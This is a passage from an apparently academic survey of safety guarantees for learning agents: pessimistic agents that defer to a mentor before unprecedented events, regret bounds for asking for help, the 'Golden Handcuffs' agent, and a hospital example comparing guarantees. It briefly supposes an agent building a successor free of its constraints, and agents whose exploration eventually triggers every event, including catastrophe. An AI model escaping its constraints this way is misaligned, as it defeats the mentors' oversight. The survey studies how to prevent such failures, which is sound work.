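This argument doesn't bound how long the agent will take to catch up. Cohen and Hutter knew of no finite performance bounds for environments this general, but Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, have since proved convergence rates for a related agent.

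### Unprecedented events

An event E is a set of histories that each end with an action. E *happens* at step t if the history h_t followed by the action a_t belongs to that set. It is *unprecedented* if it hasn't happened at any earlier step. Pressing a particular button for the first time is one example. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses the same definition and gives the example of an action that will probably send an email to the White House.

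The main safety result, Theorem 11, holds for any event E that is simple enough to check:

P[ for every t: if E has not happened before t, then E does not happen at t, or the mentor chose a_t ] ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ))

The probability covers the agent's whole lifetime in the true environment, including the random choices of the agent and the mentor. As before, w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment. The constant c_E compares that weight with the weight of another world-model, μ_E, which behaves exactly like μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever:

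c_E = w(μ_E) / w(μ)

The product c_E × w(μ) therefore equals w(μ_E), and the chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w(μ_E), which goes to 0 as β approaches 1.

Cohen and Hutter let M contain every world-model that runs within certain limits on time and memory. E is "simple enough to check" if the model μ_E, which has to simulate μ and check at every step whether E has happened, also stays within those limits. Each check may therefore use only about 1/t of the time allowed for a whole history of t steps, and no more memory than the limits allow. If M contains all polynomial-time world-models, E can be any event that a program can recognize in polynomial time. A designer has to know roughly how hard a catastrophe would be to recognize, but doesn't have to define it.

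### Why the agent holds back

The proof depends on the fact that no evidence can count against μ_E until E happens.

1. Before E, the models μ and μ_E give the same probability to every observation and reward. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio stays at c_E.
2. The models left out of the top set have a total weight below 1 − β. While the posterior weight of μ_E is above 1 − β, then, μ_E must be in the top set.
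3. According to μ_E, any policy whose next action triggers E earns nothing from then on. Its pessimistic value is therefore 0. If some other policy has a positive pessimistic value, the agent prefers that policy. If none has, then Y = 0 and the agent asks the mentor.
4. The posterior weight of the truth could still fall because of misleading data, and the weight of μ_E would fall with it. Doob's martingale inequality limits this risk: the chance that the truth's weight ever drops to 1/c of its prior value is at most 1/c.

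Step 4 works because 1/w(μ|h_t) behaves like a gambler's wealth in a fair game, where the expected wealth after the next round equals the present wealth. If the wealth rose c-fold with probability greater than 1/c, a gambler who stopped playing after the rise would profit on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. Setting 1/c equal to (1 − β)/(c_E × w(μ)) gives the theorem.

Only the bad luck in step 4 can break the guarantee, and it is the same for every event. The proof therefore also shows, though the theorem doesn't state it, that with the probability given for one event, the agent respects precedent simultaneously for all events whose c_E is at least as large, including events nobody has thought of. With a held-out test, by contrast, each additional constraint uses up some of the allowance for error.

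### How close to 1 β has to be

A common choice of prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit in the shortest program that implements it. Suppose that the true environment takes 20 bits, so w(μ) = 2^−20, and that detecting E adds 10 more, so c_E = 2^−10. Then w(μ_E) is 2^−30, or about 9.3 × 10^−10. For 99% assurance the designer needs

1 − β ≤ 0.01 × 9.3 × 10^−10 ≈ 9.3 × 10^−12

which means setting β to 0.9999999999907. The agent would then have to include every world-model with a posterior weight above about one in a hundred billion, and any of them could rule out a plan.

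These figures are generous, because 20 bits is less than three characters of ordinary text. If the environment and the event together took 1,000 bits to describe, 1 − β would have to be below 10^−303.

Cohen and Hutter reply that w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks. The mentor could take the first N actions while the agent only watches, and the agent could then use its posterior as a new prior, in which μ might have a large weight. If watching raised that weight to one half, 1 − β in the example could be about 5 × 10^−6, which is half a million times larger. But watching helps only with w(μ). It doesn't change c_E if E never happens, because μ and μ_E fit the data equally well. For the same reason, each such μ_E keeps its weight relative to μ, so the weight of μ can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Guarding against a complicated catastrophe therefore still requires a very small 1 − β, however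 long the mentor has been in charge.

### Who takes the last step

Theorem 11 concerns the action that completes an event, which may come long after the action that made it inevitable. Suppose E is the event that the record shows a patient's death. The agent gives a harmful drug on Monday, and the patient dies on Tuesday. Whatever anyone does next completes E, so every policy has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent asks the mentor. The mentor takes some action and E happens, which satisfies the theorem even though the agent killed the patient.

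The forum post introducing Cohen and Hutter's agent addresses this by treating "Taking an action that will eventually cause E with probability at least p" as an event itself, which happens on Monday. The theorem applies to this event if a program can recognize it within the limits on M, but predicting a death may take far more computation than reading about one in the record. The post's example is the event "Everyone is probably about to be dead", whose definition includes the prediction.

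Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with the same probability as in Theorem 11, an unprecedented event is of no instrumental use to the agent. If a plan includes such an event, however far ahead, the plan's pessimistic value from that point on is 0, so the agent has no reason to cause the event for the sake of later reward. It could still collect reward on the way to a disaster it had failed to foresee.

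### Staying within the mentor's range without copying the mentor

Corollary 12 applies the theorem to the event "taking an action that the mentor has zero probability of taking in this situation". The mentor by definition never causes this event, and the agent probably never causes it first, so it probably never happens. As β approaches 1, the probability that the agent takes only actions the mentor might take goes to 1. The result again requires that a program can decide, within the limits, whether the mentor's probability is zero. The corollary also doesn't rule out actions that a human mentor takes with a tiny but nonzero probability, such as one in a billion.

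Cohen and Hutter found that a very pessimistic agent would not become indistinguishable from its mentor. In their counterexample, the two actions are heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so the mentor's value is always 3/4.

By Corollary 6, the agent's value must be at least 3/4 in the limit at every step, including steps where it is about to choose tails. If it alternated between tails and heads, its value just before each tails would be slightly under 3/4, because the lower reward would come first and discounting gives earlier rewards more weight. It therefore has to choose extra heads to compensate. By Theorem 15, the long-run share of heads is strictly above one half with probability 1, whatever β is. With γ = 0.9, the proof guarantees only about 51% heads.

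That is enough for a statistician to notice. Suppose an observer is trying to tell whether a coin is fair or slightly biased toward heads, and let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% sure it isn't fair. E would have only a small probability if the mentor made every choice, but it has probability 1 with the agent in place.

This is consistent with Theorem 11 if the mentor makes the choice that causes E. Counting heads is easy, so the theorem implies that the agent shouldn't be the first to cause E. When β is high and one more heads would convince the observer, the agent chooses tails or asks. It can't do this forever and still match the mentor's reward, so it keeps asking now and then until one of the mentor's flips comes up heads when one more is enough. Here the outcome is harmless, and even welcome, because heads gives a higher reward. But the example shows that an event can be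 very unlikely under the mentor alone and certain under the agent and mentor together, without the agent violating its guarantee.

### What the results assume

The theorems rest on different assumptions, and the safety result needs fewer of them than the performance results do.

| Assumption | Matching the mentor, rarely asking | Respecting precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The true environment is in M | needed | needed |
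| True rewards never fall below some fixed positive number | needed | not needed |
| The mentor's policy is among the mentor-models | needed | not needed |
| A program can check for E within the limits on M | not needed | needed |
| The agent has unlimited computing power | needed | needed |

Rewards must stay above zero so that the agent can learn that models that predict zero reward are wrong about its normal behavior. If true rewards could be zero, the agent might keep finding that Y = 0 and keep asking the mentor. That would be tedious for the mentor but wouldn't make the agent less safe.

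A designer can make the first assumption nearly harmless by letting M include every world-model that a computer program could approximate. But a larger class generally leaves less prior weight for the true world-model and makes the calculation harder.

The calculation is infeasible in any case, except for very simple classes of models. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that finds an approximately optimal action by listing every possible future up to a horizon. With γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. With only two actions, two observations and two rewards, each step has eight possible outcomes, so the agent would have to consider more than 10^414 futures at every decision.

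Any practical version will therefore be an approximation, and the proofs don't cover approximations. In the doctoral thesis *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation*, Cohen (2023) identifies better ways of measuring a model's uncertainty as the main need, and contributes a faster method for one family of statistical models. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later blog post, suggests replacing the search for the worst model with training. An adversary learns a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while still fitting past observations nearly as well as the best model. The agent then practices inside that world-model, where it can try new actions, so they are no longer unfamiliar when it encounters them in the world.

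### Whether the agent can beat its mentor

An agent that only imitated its mentor would also reach the mentor's level and defer to it less and less often. The case for the pessimistic agent therefore depends on its doing better than the mentor, which nobody has proved outside toy problems like the coin flip.

Cohen and Hutter explain why a stronger theorem would be unwelcome. The only stronger performance guarantee known for such general environments was *asymptotic optimality*, under which an agent's value approaches the best achievable. An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying things to be sure of finding the best policy. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, if no heaven-like state of guaranteed high reward is available, then for every event, including its own destruction, such an agent eventually either makes it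 happen or loses regular access to it.

So they argue informally that with β near 0, the agent plans around its single most probable world-model and should be close to optimal, whereas humans don't seem to be. Unless performance drops suddenly as β rises, a more pessimistic agent should still do somewhat better than a human. They also tentatively suggest that people very often miss patterns in their surroundings that are 99% likely to be real, given what they have seen. An agent with β = 0.99 could be expected to exploit those patterns.

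This is plausible for β = 0.99, but the safety guarantee needs a much higher value. At the β in the worked example, the agent could rely on a pattern only if the chance that it was a coincidence were below about one in a hundred billion. Few of the patterns that people overlook are that certain. The arguments for usefulness and safety therefore apply to different values of β. Cohen concedes much of this in the forum post about his and Hutter's agent. He doubts how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust, and expects that it would need more observations before it started to act.

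In the same discussion, Shah worried that such an agent might always defer. Corollary 7 rules that out for any β below 1, although the mentor might have to wait a very long time. Shah's broader objection, which is harder to answer, is that it is unclear whether any method that ignores the difference between good and bad outcomes can be cautious enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

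The theorem applies to good events as much as to bad ones. The first use of a better drug and the first cure of some disease are both unprecedented events. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their own agent has the same problem, because it won't achieve an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has. They suggest using more capable or more adventurous mentors, if someone can establish that those mentors are safe.

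The trouble comes from μ_E. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar earlier idea, Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior". An agent with this prior strongly believes that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. Theorists treat this as a flaw, since the agent may never learn to act well. Cohen and Hutter put the same kind of belief to good use, and because their agent plans for the worst case, the belief needs only a tiny weight to have an effect. But the agent can't tell whether such a belief is true until someone else has tested it.

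*Safety cases for Pessimism* proposes being pessimistic only about certain questions. For instance, an agent given examples of truths and lies could assume the worst about whether it is lying, but weigh other risks normally. It could then ignore far-fetched risks, such as the possibility that God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This should make the agent much more useful, but someone must choose the questions in advance, which the original theorem doesn't require.

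## Mentor guarantees with rates, and where the comparison starts

Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee compares the agent with its mentor starting from whatever situation the agent has reached. Plaut and colleagues object that this ignores any damage the agent has already done. In the "Heaven or Hell" example, an agent that has landed in Hell still matches its mentor.

Plaut and colleagues therefore compare two separate runs. The agent and the mentor start from the same state, each acts alone for T steps, and the agent's *regret* is

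E[ mentor's total reward on the mentor's run ] − E[ agent's total reward on the agent's run ]

If every step earns 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has a regret of 999 over 1,000 steps. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret per step tends to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. An algorithm with even a fixed 1% chance of ending up in Hell doesn't qualify, because its expected regret per step stays near 0.01 however large T gets.

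*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had raised a similar objection to theories that divide an agent's life into episodes and judge each episode starting from the state where the last one ended. An agent can fall into a trap and still do well by that standard. Algorithms that meet it in sufficiently general environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Asymptotic optimality has the same flaw, and Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed that it is dangerous for the agent itself.

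The objection applies to Cohen and Hutter's theorem about reward. Their theorem about unprecedented events partly answers it, because an agent that respects precedent won't be the first to take the action that leads to Hell. But this second theorem covers only events that a program can recognize within the agent's limits, so a disaster that is harder to recognize could still ruin the agent without violating either theorem.

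### Traps, when the possibilities are few

Kosoy gave an early guarantee that counts the cost of traps. The agent has N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the habits of an advisor, and there are finitely many states and actions. The advisor must never take an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, and must take one of the best actions with probability above some ε. The agent then works in short intervals:

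1. At the start of an interval, draw one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities, and adopt the best policy for it.
2. Before each action, check whether the advisor might take that action here under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it.
3. Otherwise, let the advisor choose.
4. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard any hypothesis that has become too improbable.

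The check in step 2 works because the advisor never enters a trap, so anything the advisor might do is safe. Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can outperform a mediocre advisor. If no action is dangerous, even an advisor who chooses actions at random qualifies, and the agent still learns to act well.

A discount of γ gives an effective horizon of H = 1/(1 − γ) steps. The total regret grows in proportion to H^(3/4) and the number of delegations to H^(1/4), so both become small relative to the horizon as it grows, but the horizon needed can be very long. Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, ε is 0.1, and a recoverable mistake loses about ten steps' reward. If we set the theorem's unspecified constant to 1, the bound on regret falls to 10% of the maximum reward only at a horizon of about 3 × 10^12 steps.

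The condition on the advisor is also strict. An advisor who takes a fatal action once in a billion visits doesn't qualify. Step 2 would classify that action as safe, and the agent might then take it at every opportunity.

### Why rare questions can be fatal

With finitely many states, an agent can eventually ask the mentor about all of them. In most real settings the same situation never recurs, so the agent has to judge which past answers apply. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem by considering only survival, not ordinary reward.

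At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who has a fixed policy. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent never observes this probability. The product of these probabilities over all T steps is the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance in the same situations minus its own.

Here the total regret has to tend to zero, which is much harder than making the average do so. An agent that made 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps would have an error rate of only 1%, but if each mistake cut its chance of survival by 10%, its chance of surviving them all would be 0.9^100, or about 0.003%.

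The paper assumes *local generalization* so that the agent can learn from similar cases. If the agent copies the mentor's action from one situation in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own choice would give in the new situation by at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot.

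This assumption alone isn't enough. In the worst case, any algorithm that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even if the mentor never would. The proof represents situations as numbers between 0 and 1 and divides that range into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing which is safe in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in any other.

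Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent must guess in at least 90% of the sections. With L = 1, the dangerous action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and the agent takes it about half the time when guessing. Its chance of surviving to the end is about 1 in 77,000.

### Following a default learner and asking about the unfamiliar

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of a class's complexity is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "treat if the score is above a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. The positive results hold if the VC dimension is finite and the situations don't cluster too tightly, or if a stricter measure of complexity, the Littlestone dimension,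 is finite.

The 2024 paper gave an algorithm for survival alone and left open whether an agent could also earn high reward when its actions have permanent effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* answers that it can. With two possible actions, its algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Let the candidate policies vote on an action, with more weight for those that have predicted the mentor well.
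2. Find the most similar past situation in which the agent asked because it was in unfamiliar territory and the mentor took that same action.
3. If that situation is more than a distance ε away, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does, and remember the case. Otherwise take the proposed action.
4. On a small random share of steps, ask anyway, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.

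The random questions limit how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and the distance check limits the risk from each departure. Let n be the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent departs from the mentor about T^(1/(2n+2)) times. Each departure adds at most Lε to the risk, where the algorithm sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). Multiplying the two gives a total risk of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), which tends to zero as T grows.

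To get from survival to reward, Plaut and colleagues split the regret into two parts. One is the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the situations the agent reaches. The other is the loss from reaching worse situations in the first place. A departure that slightly changes the probabilities of what happens next can affect every later step, so the second part can be up to T times the total risk. The regret is therefore of order

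T × T^(−1/(2n+2)) = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The number of questions grows at the same rate. The 2024 paper's algorithm asked more often, with an exponent of (4n+1)/(4n+2), although its total risk fell slightly faster.

The agent never uses the rewards it earns. It learns only what the mentor would do, so this guarantee gives it no way to outperform the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent has one.

### The cost of many dimensions

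The exponent is below 1 for every n, which is all that "no-regret" requires, but it quickly approaches 1 as n grows. The table omits constants and logarithms and assumes rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Dimensions n | Exponent | Regret per step after a million steps | Steps until regret per step falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.03 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.10 | 10^6 |
| 5 | 0.917 | 0.32 | 10^12 |
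| 10 | 0.955 | 0.53 | 10^22 |
| 243 | 0.998 | 0.97 | 10^488 |

The last row uses the number of features in the diuretic study. A regret of 0.97 per step allows almost any behavior, and the bound on questions would let the agent ask at nearly every step.

This happens because the agent needs a remembered case near every situation it might meet. Halving the permitted distance multiplies the number of cases needed by about 2^n. A good encoding of situations into a few meaningful dimensions would greatly reduce that number, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find one.

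Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. Building the list of candidate policies takes a great deal of computation. The agent also has to measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has built one. It must observe its situation fully and know the class that contains the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a log of past decisions at the start, so that it wouldn't have to cover the whole space by asking the mentor. A hospital would usually have such a log.

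### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen prove a rate without a measure of distance or a Markov assumption. Their "Golden Handcuffs" agent averages over every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer chooses. An agent with a long record of rewards between 0 and 1 has at most 1 to gain from a novel scheme and as much as L to lose.

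The agent normally takes the action with the highest expected value. It hands control to a mentor in two cases:

- If the highest expected value it can find is −1 or lower, a mentor takes that step.
- At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn what its mentors are able to achieve.

If the agent assigns probability p to receiving −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. The agent must therefore defer once p reaches 2/(L + 1). With L = 2^20, or about a million, it must defer whenever it assigns permanent disaster a probability of at least about 1 in 524,000.

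For an event E, let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognizes it. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent never causes E before one of its mentors does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E or L. As in Cohen and Hutter's proof, some hypothesis fits all past data and predicts disaster as soon as E happens. That hypothesis has a weight of roughly 2^(−K(E)), so a large enough L makes it dominate the average. An action that triggers E then has a value of −1 or less. The agent only acts for itself when its best action is worth more than that, so it can't choose E.

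This improves on Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem because it has no failure probability and doesn't require L to grow with the complexity of the true environment.

The protection can also extend beyond the first occurrence of E. The agent can cause E for the nth time only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L / 2^(K(E) + C). If that ratio is 1,000, the mentors must be responsible for the first 36 occurrences. A large enough L can therefore prevent the agent from repeating a mentor's careless act after a single occurrence.

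### What a large L costs

The performance result bounds how often the agent falls short of its best mentor, excluding mentors it almost never selects. For any ε > 0, the expected number of steps in the first T steps on which the agent falls short by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so the expected share of such steps tends to zero.

Behind this is a bound on the sum of the squared shortfalls over T steps. One of its terms is 6(L + 1)² T^(2/3). No shortfall can exceed 1, so the sum can't exceed T in any case, and the bound is uninformative until

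T > 6(L + 1)² T^(2/3), or T > 216(L + 1)^6

Suppose K(E) + C is 20, which is small for a real catastrophe. Then L must be at least 2^20, and this term alone makes the bound uninformative for the first 2.9 × 10^38 steps. At a billion decisions per second, those steps would take about 9 × 10^21 years. Each extra bit in the description of the catastrophe doubles L and multiplies this time by 64.

These are upper bounds, and the agent might learn far sooner. Other parts of the analysis better indicate how much work the mentors would have. With γ = 0.99, each random handover around step one million would last about 230 steps and begin about 100 steps after the previous one ended, so the mentors would be in charge 70% of the time. Their share would drop to 10% only after about 50 billion steps. The expected number of deferrals for safety is at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight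 of the true environment. This bound is about 1.5 billion if w is 2^−20.

The starting-point objection applies here too, because the theorem measures the shortfall from the agent's own history. Only the safety result keeps the agent out of Hell, and it covers only events for which K(E) is at most log₂ L − C. If a designer lowers L to make the performance bound useful sooner, the safety result covers fewer disasters.

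Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that nobody can compute their agent's decisions exactly, and that only experiments can show whether some L is both safe and useful enough for real tasks. The guarantee also depends on mentors never causing the bad event, even when they take over in a situation the agent created. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took over the original agent might be too late to stop the successor.

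### Comparing events with what the demonstrator would have caused

In the coin-flipping example from Cohen and Hutter's paper, an event that was very unlikely under the mentor alone became certain once the agent joined in. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) prove a bound on this kind of change in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. They compare an event's probability when their agent is running to its probability if the human demonstrator had made every decision from the start, so the comparison includes the effects of the agent's earlier mistakes.

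The agent only tries to imitate the demonstrator. It keeps a set of models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to it. It asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The agent takes the first action with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.4, and asks with probability 0.1. As long as the true model is one of the leading models, the agent never chooses an action itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

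A parameter α sets how improbable a model can be and still count as a leader. The true model stays among the leaders forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight, so α should be well below w. The agent's chance of asking tends to zero. An event that is sufficiently improbable under the demonstrator remains improbable under the agent.

One experiment tested this on a simulated travel agency, where the demonstrator recommends restaurants to three clients who leave if the recommendations stop suiting them. The agent started with 531,441 possible models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

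The theorem is far weaker than this result suggests. With the agency's settings (α = 10^−14 and 17 possible actions), the bound on the probability that the agent causes an event drops below 1 only if the demonstrator would cause that event with probability below about 10^(−2.7 × 10^19). The bound therefore limits the agent's chance of doing things the demonstrator would never do, but it sets no useful limit on an accident the demonstrator would cause one time in a billion.

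The bound grows with the cube of 1/α, and the researchers don't know whether a better one is possible. They name two other weaknesses: the true demonstrator must be among the models, and choosing α requires a good guess at w. The environment must also respond the same way whether the agent or the human acts. The guarantee wouldn't apply if, for example, a client could tell the agent from the human and minded the difference.

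### When there is nobody to ask

Mentors are expensive, and there may not be enough of them for every deployed system. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) consider an agent that can only follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 and can lose an arbitrarily large amount. The policy is known to be beneficial in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

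They prove that caution is necessary. If extreme cases are common enough that the average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, an algorithm that always follows the policy on its first step can have infinite expected regret. Standard algorithms do something like this, since they begin by trying every action once.

No algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its regret per step tends to zero if every situation lies at a distance of T. The policy might be worth 1 everywhere, or it might be disastrous at that distance, and the agent can't find out which without risking the disaster.

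Liaw and Plaut's algorithm falls between these extremes. It sets a trusted region of radius ln T around the familiar situation and abstains outside it. For a million steps, the radius is about 13.8, so one mistake inside the region causes a loss of at most about 14L. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until evidence shows that this is harmful there.

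If situations arise independently from a fixed distribution, the regret is of order

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) + T × P(distance > ln T)

ignoring constants and logarithms in the first term. The second term is the price of abstaining in distant situations where the policy might have worked. In ten dimensions, the first term falls to 0.1 per step after about 10^12 steps, compared with 10^22 for the agent that asks for help. But this problem is easier, because the agent's actions don't affect which situations come next.

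The model also has no irreparable errors. Any single loss is finite, so a long enough run can make up for it. Liaw and Plaut suggest studying inescapable traps as a next step. Their guarantee also requires an action that is safe everywhere. A factory robot can often just stop, but for a patient with fluid in the lungs, withholding the drug can be fatal.

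## One decision problem under every guarantee

The guarantees are easiest to compare on a problem small enough to work out by hand. In this invented example, a program repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B gives 0.8, except that with probability 0.001 it gives 0.01 and does grave harm that the reward doesn't otherwise reflect. In a hospital, B might be a treatment that gets people home sooner but causes a permanent injury once in a thousand uses, where the injury's only effect on the reward is a low score for that use.

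The current policy takes B at random on 5% of decisions. It is both the baseline and the mentor, and the hospital has a log of 10,000 of the policy's decisions. Nothing carries over from one decision to the next.

| Policy | Average pay | Harms per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.500 | 0 |
| Baseline | 0.515 | 50 |
| Always B | 0.799 | 1,000 |

### Guarantees on return

About 500 of the logged decisions use B. The chance that none of them did harm is 0.999^500, or 0.61, so the log is more likely than not to contain no harm.

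In that case B's average in the log is 0.8. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple concentration inequality, gives a 95% lower bound of 0.8 − √(ln 20 / 1,000), or about 0.745. This is far above the baseline's 0.515, so every method that judges by return lets the program take B every time:

- The held-out test uses 8,000 of the decisions, and each B among them gets a weight of 1/0.05 = 20. The lower bound on the return from always taking B is about 0.74 with the t-test and 0.67 with the exact inequality.
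- SPIBB with N∧ = 100 treats both actions as well observed and gives all the probability to B.
- Methods that maximize a lower bound choose B. Relative pessimism does too, because the lowest plausible value of B is higher than the highest plausible value of A.

The new policy's return is 55% higher than the baseline's, so the guarantees of all of these methods hold, even though the new policy causes harm 20 times as often as the baseline.

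One injury in the log would make no difference, because it would lower the average of the 500 uses by only 0.0016. About 146 of the 500 uses would have to cause injuries before the Hoeffding bound fell to the baseline's level. With N∧ above 500, SPIBB would have kept B at 5%, but only because B was rare. A log ten times as long would have removed that restriction.

### A test on the harm itself

A Seldonian test can limit the harm directly if someone recorded the injuries. For example, the user can require that harm be no more frequent than under the baseline, which means a rate of at most 0.00005.

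After N uses of B without harm, the exact 95% upper bound on B's harm rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement-learning policies, where about 45 episodes without a failure certify a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence. For 500 uses of B, the bound is about 0.006, 120 times the rate the user will accept, so the test returns "No Solution Found". Lowering the bound to the acceptable rate of 0.00005 would take about 60,000 uses without harm, and the baseline would need 1.2 million decisions to produce them.

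That is the right answer, and more data wouldn't change it. B's true injury rate is one in a thousand uses, so 60,000 uses would include about 60 injuries. As before, the test needs an exact bound, because B would pass a t-test.

The protection also depends on the harm rate the user is willing to tolerate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 clean trials are enough to rule out a harm rate of 1% with a 5% chance of error. A user who tolerates 1% would therefore approve B based on this log. B's true rate is 0.1%, so the constraint would hold, but there would still be 20 times as many injuries as before.

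Kaur's paper concerns safety tests of AI models, but its arithmetic applies to any rare harm. Here, 500 clean uses would multiply the odds that B's harm rate is 0.001 rather than 0.0005 by 0.78, and a single injury among the 500 would multiply them by 1.56. Even odds would become a probability of 44% or 61%, so neither log is strong evidence about the rate. But as Kaur points out, one reproducible failure settles whether the harm is possible, which no clean record can do. In the 39% of cases where the log contains an injury, a person who read it could learn what B can do and write a constraint, but a method that looks only at returns would not use that information.

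*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) proposes reducing the number of samples needed by proving that a program works correctly on most of its inputs, then sampling only from the rest. Sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs to certify a failure rate of one in a billion. In the hospital, suppose doctors could establish that B injures only patients with a condition that 2% of patients have. Then 1,200 clean uses on those patients would be enough. An ordinary log would include that many of them only after 60,000 uses of B, so to benefit from the smaller number, the hospital would have to seek out the patients most at risk and give them B. This would be hard to defend with real patients, though it is acceptable in a simulator.

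### What the mentor's own use of B permits

Cohen and Hutter's theorem protects against events that have never happened. If the mentor takes the first 100 decisions, there is a 99.4% chance that it chooses B at least once. After that, taking B has a precedent, so the theorem doesn't protect against it. Their corollary about actions the mentor would never take doesn't apply either, because the mentor sometimes takes B.

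Pessimism about reward doesn't help here. Even a world-model that predicted every injury perfectly would rank B above A, because B's average reward is higher with the injuries included. The reward guarantee requires the agent's value to be at least 0.515 in the limit, but it doesn't restrict how often the agent may take B to exceed that value.

The theorem gives some protection against a sudden change in how often the agent takes B. "B on more than 200 of the last 1,000 decisions" is also an event, and a program can easily check for it. The mentor averages 50 and would almost never get near 200, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to go over 200. But if the count is at 200 and the agent asks for help, the mentor may happen to choose B and take the count over 200. That limit then no longer applies, as in the coin-flipping example, and the agent may go up to the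 next limit. The theorem gives no figure for the harm rate this process could eventually reach.

The imitation agent of Cohen and colleagues limits harm much better. While the true model is among its leading models, the agent itself chooses B with probability at most 0.05. If it asks the demonstrator with probability θ, the total probability of B is at most 0.05 × (1 + θ). Harm can therefore at most double on any one decision, and this excess disappears as the agent asks less often. But the agent gives up nearly all of the extra pay.

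These small excesses can multiply over many decisions, so no fixed ratio holds for whole histories. But Cohen and colleagues prove that, while the true model stays among the leaders, the KL divergence between the agent's and the demonstrator's distributions over histories grows no faster than t^(2/3) over t steps, so the average divergence per step tends to zero.

### Where the factor of 20 comes from

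A general rule explains all these results. Write h(a) for the chance that action a does harm, and assume that it doesn't depend on who chooses the action. Then

harm(new) = Σ π_new(a) h(a) = Σ [π_new(a) / π_baseline(a)] × π_baseline(a) h(a) ≤ R × harm(baseline)

where R is the largest ratio between the new policy's probability for an action and the baseline's. The second step is the reweighting identity behind importance sampling. The inequality replaces every ratio by the largest one.

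For a policy that always takes B, R is 1/0.05 = 20. The bound is exact here because all the harm comes from the action whose probability rose the most. When decisions affect later situations, the same rule holds if we replace the action probabilities with how often each policy visits each state-action pair.

The rule works without anyone knowing which action is harmful, how often it causes harm, or what the harm is. It doesn't involve the return, so a guarantee on return can't substitute for it. A hospital that wanted to promise that any such harm would happen at most twice as often as it does now would have to make sure that no action became more than twice as likely. It could then take B 10% of the time and earn 0.530.

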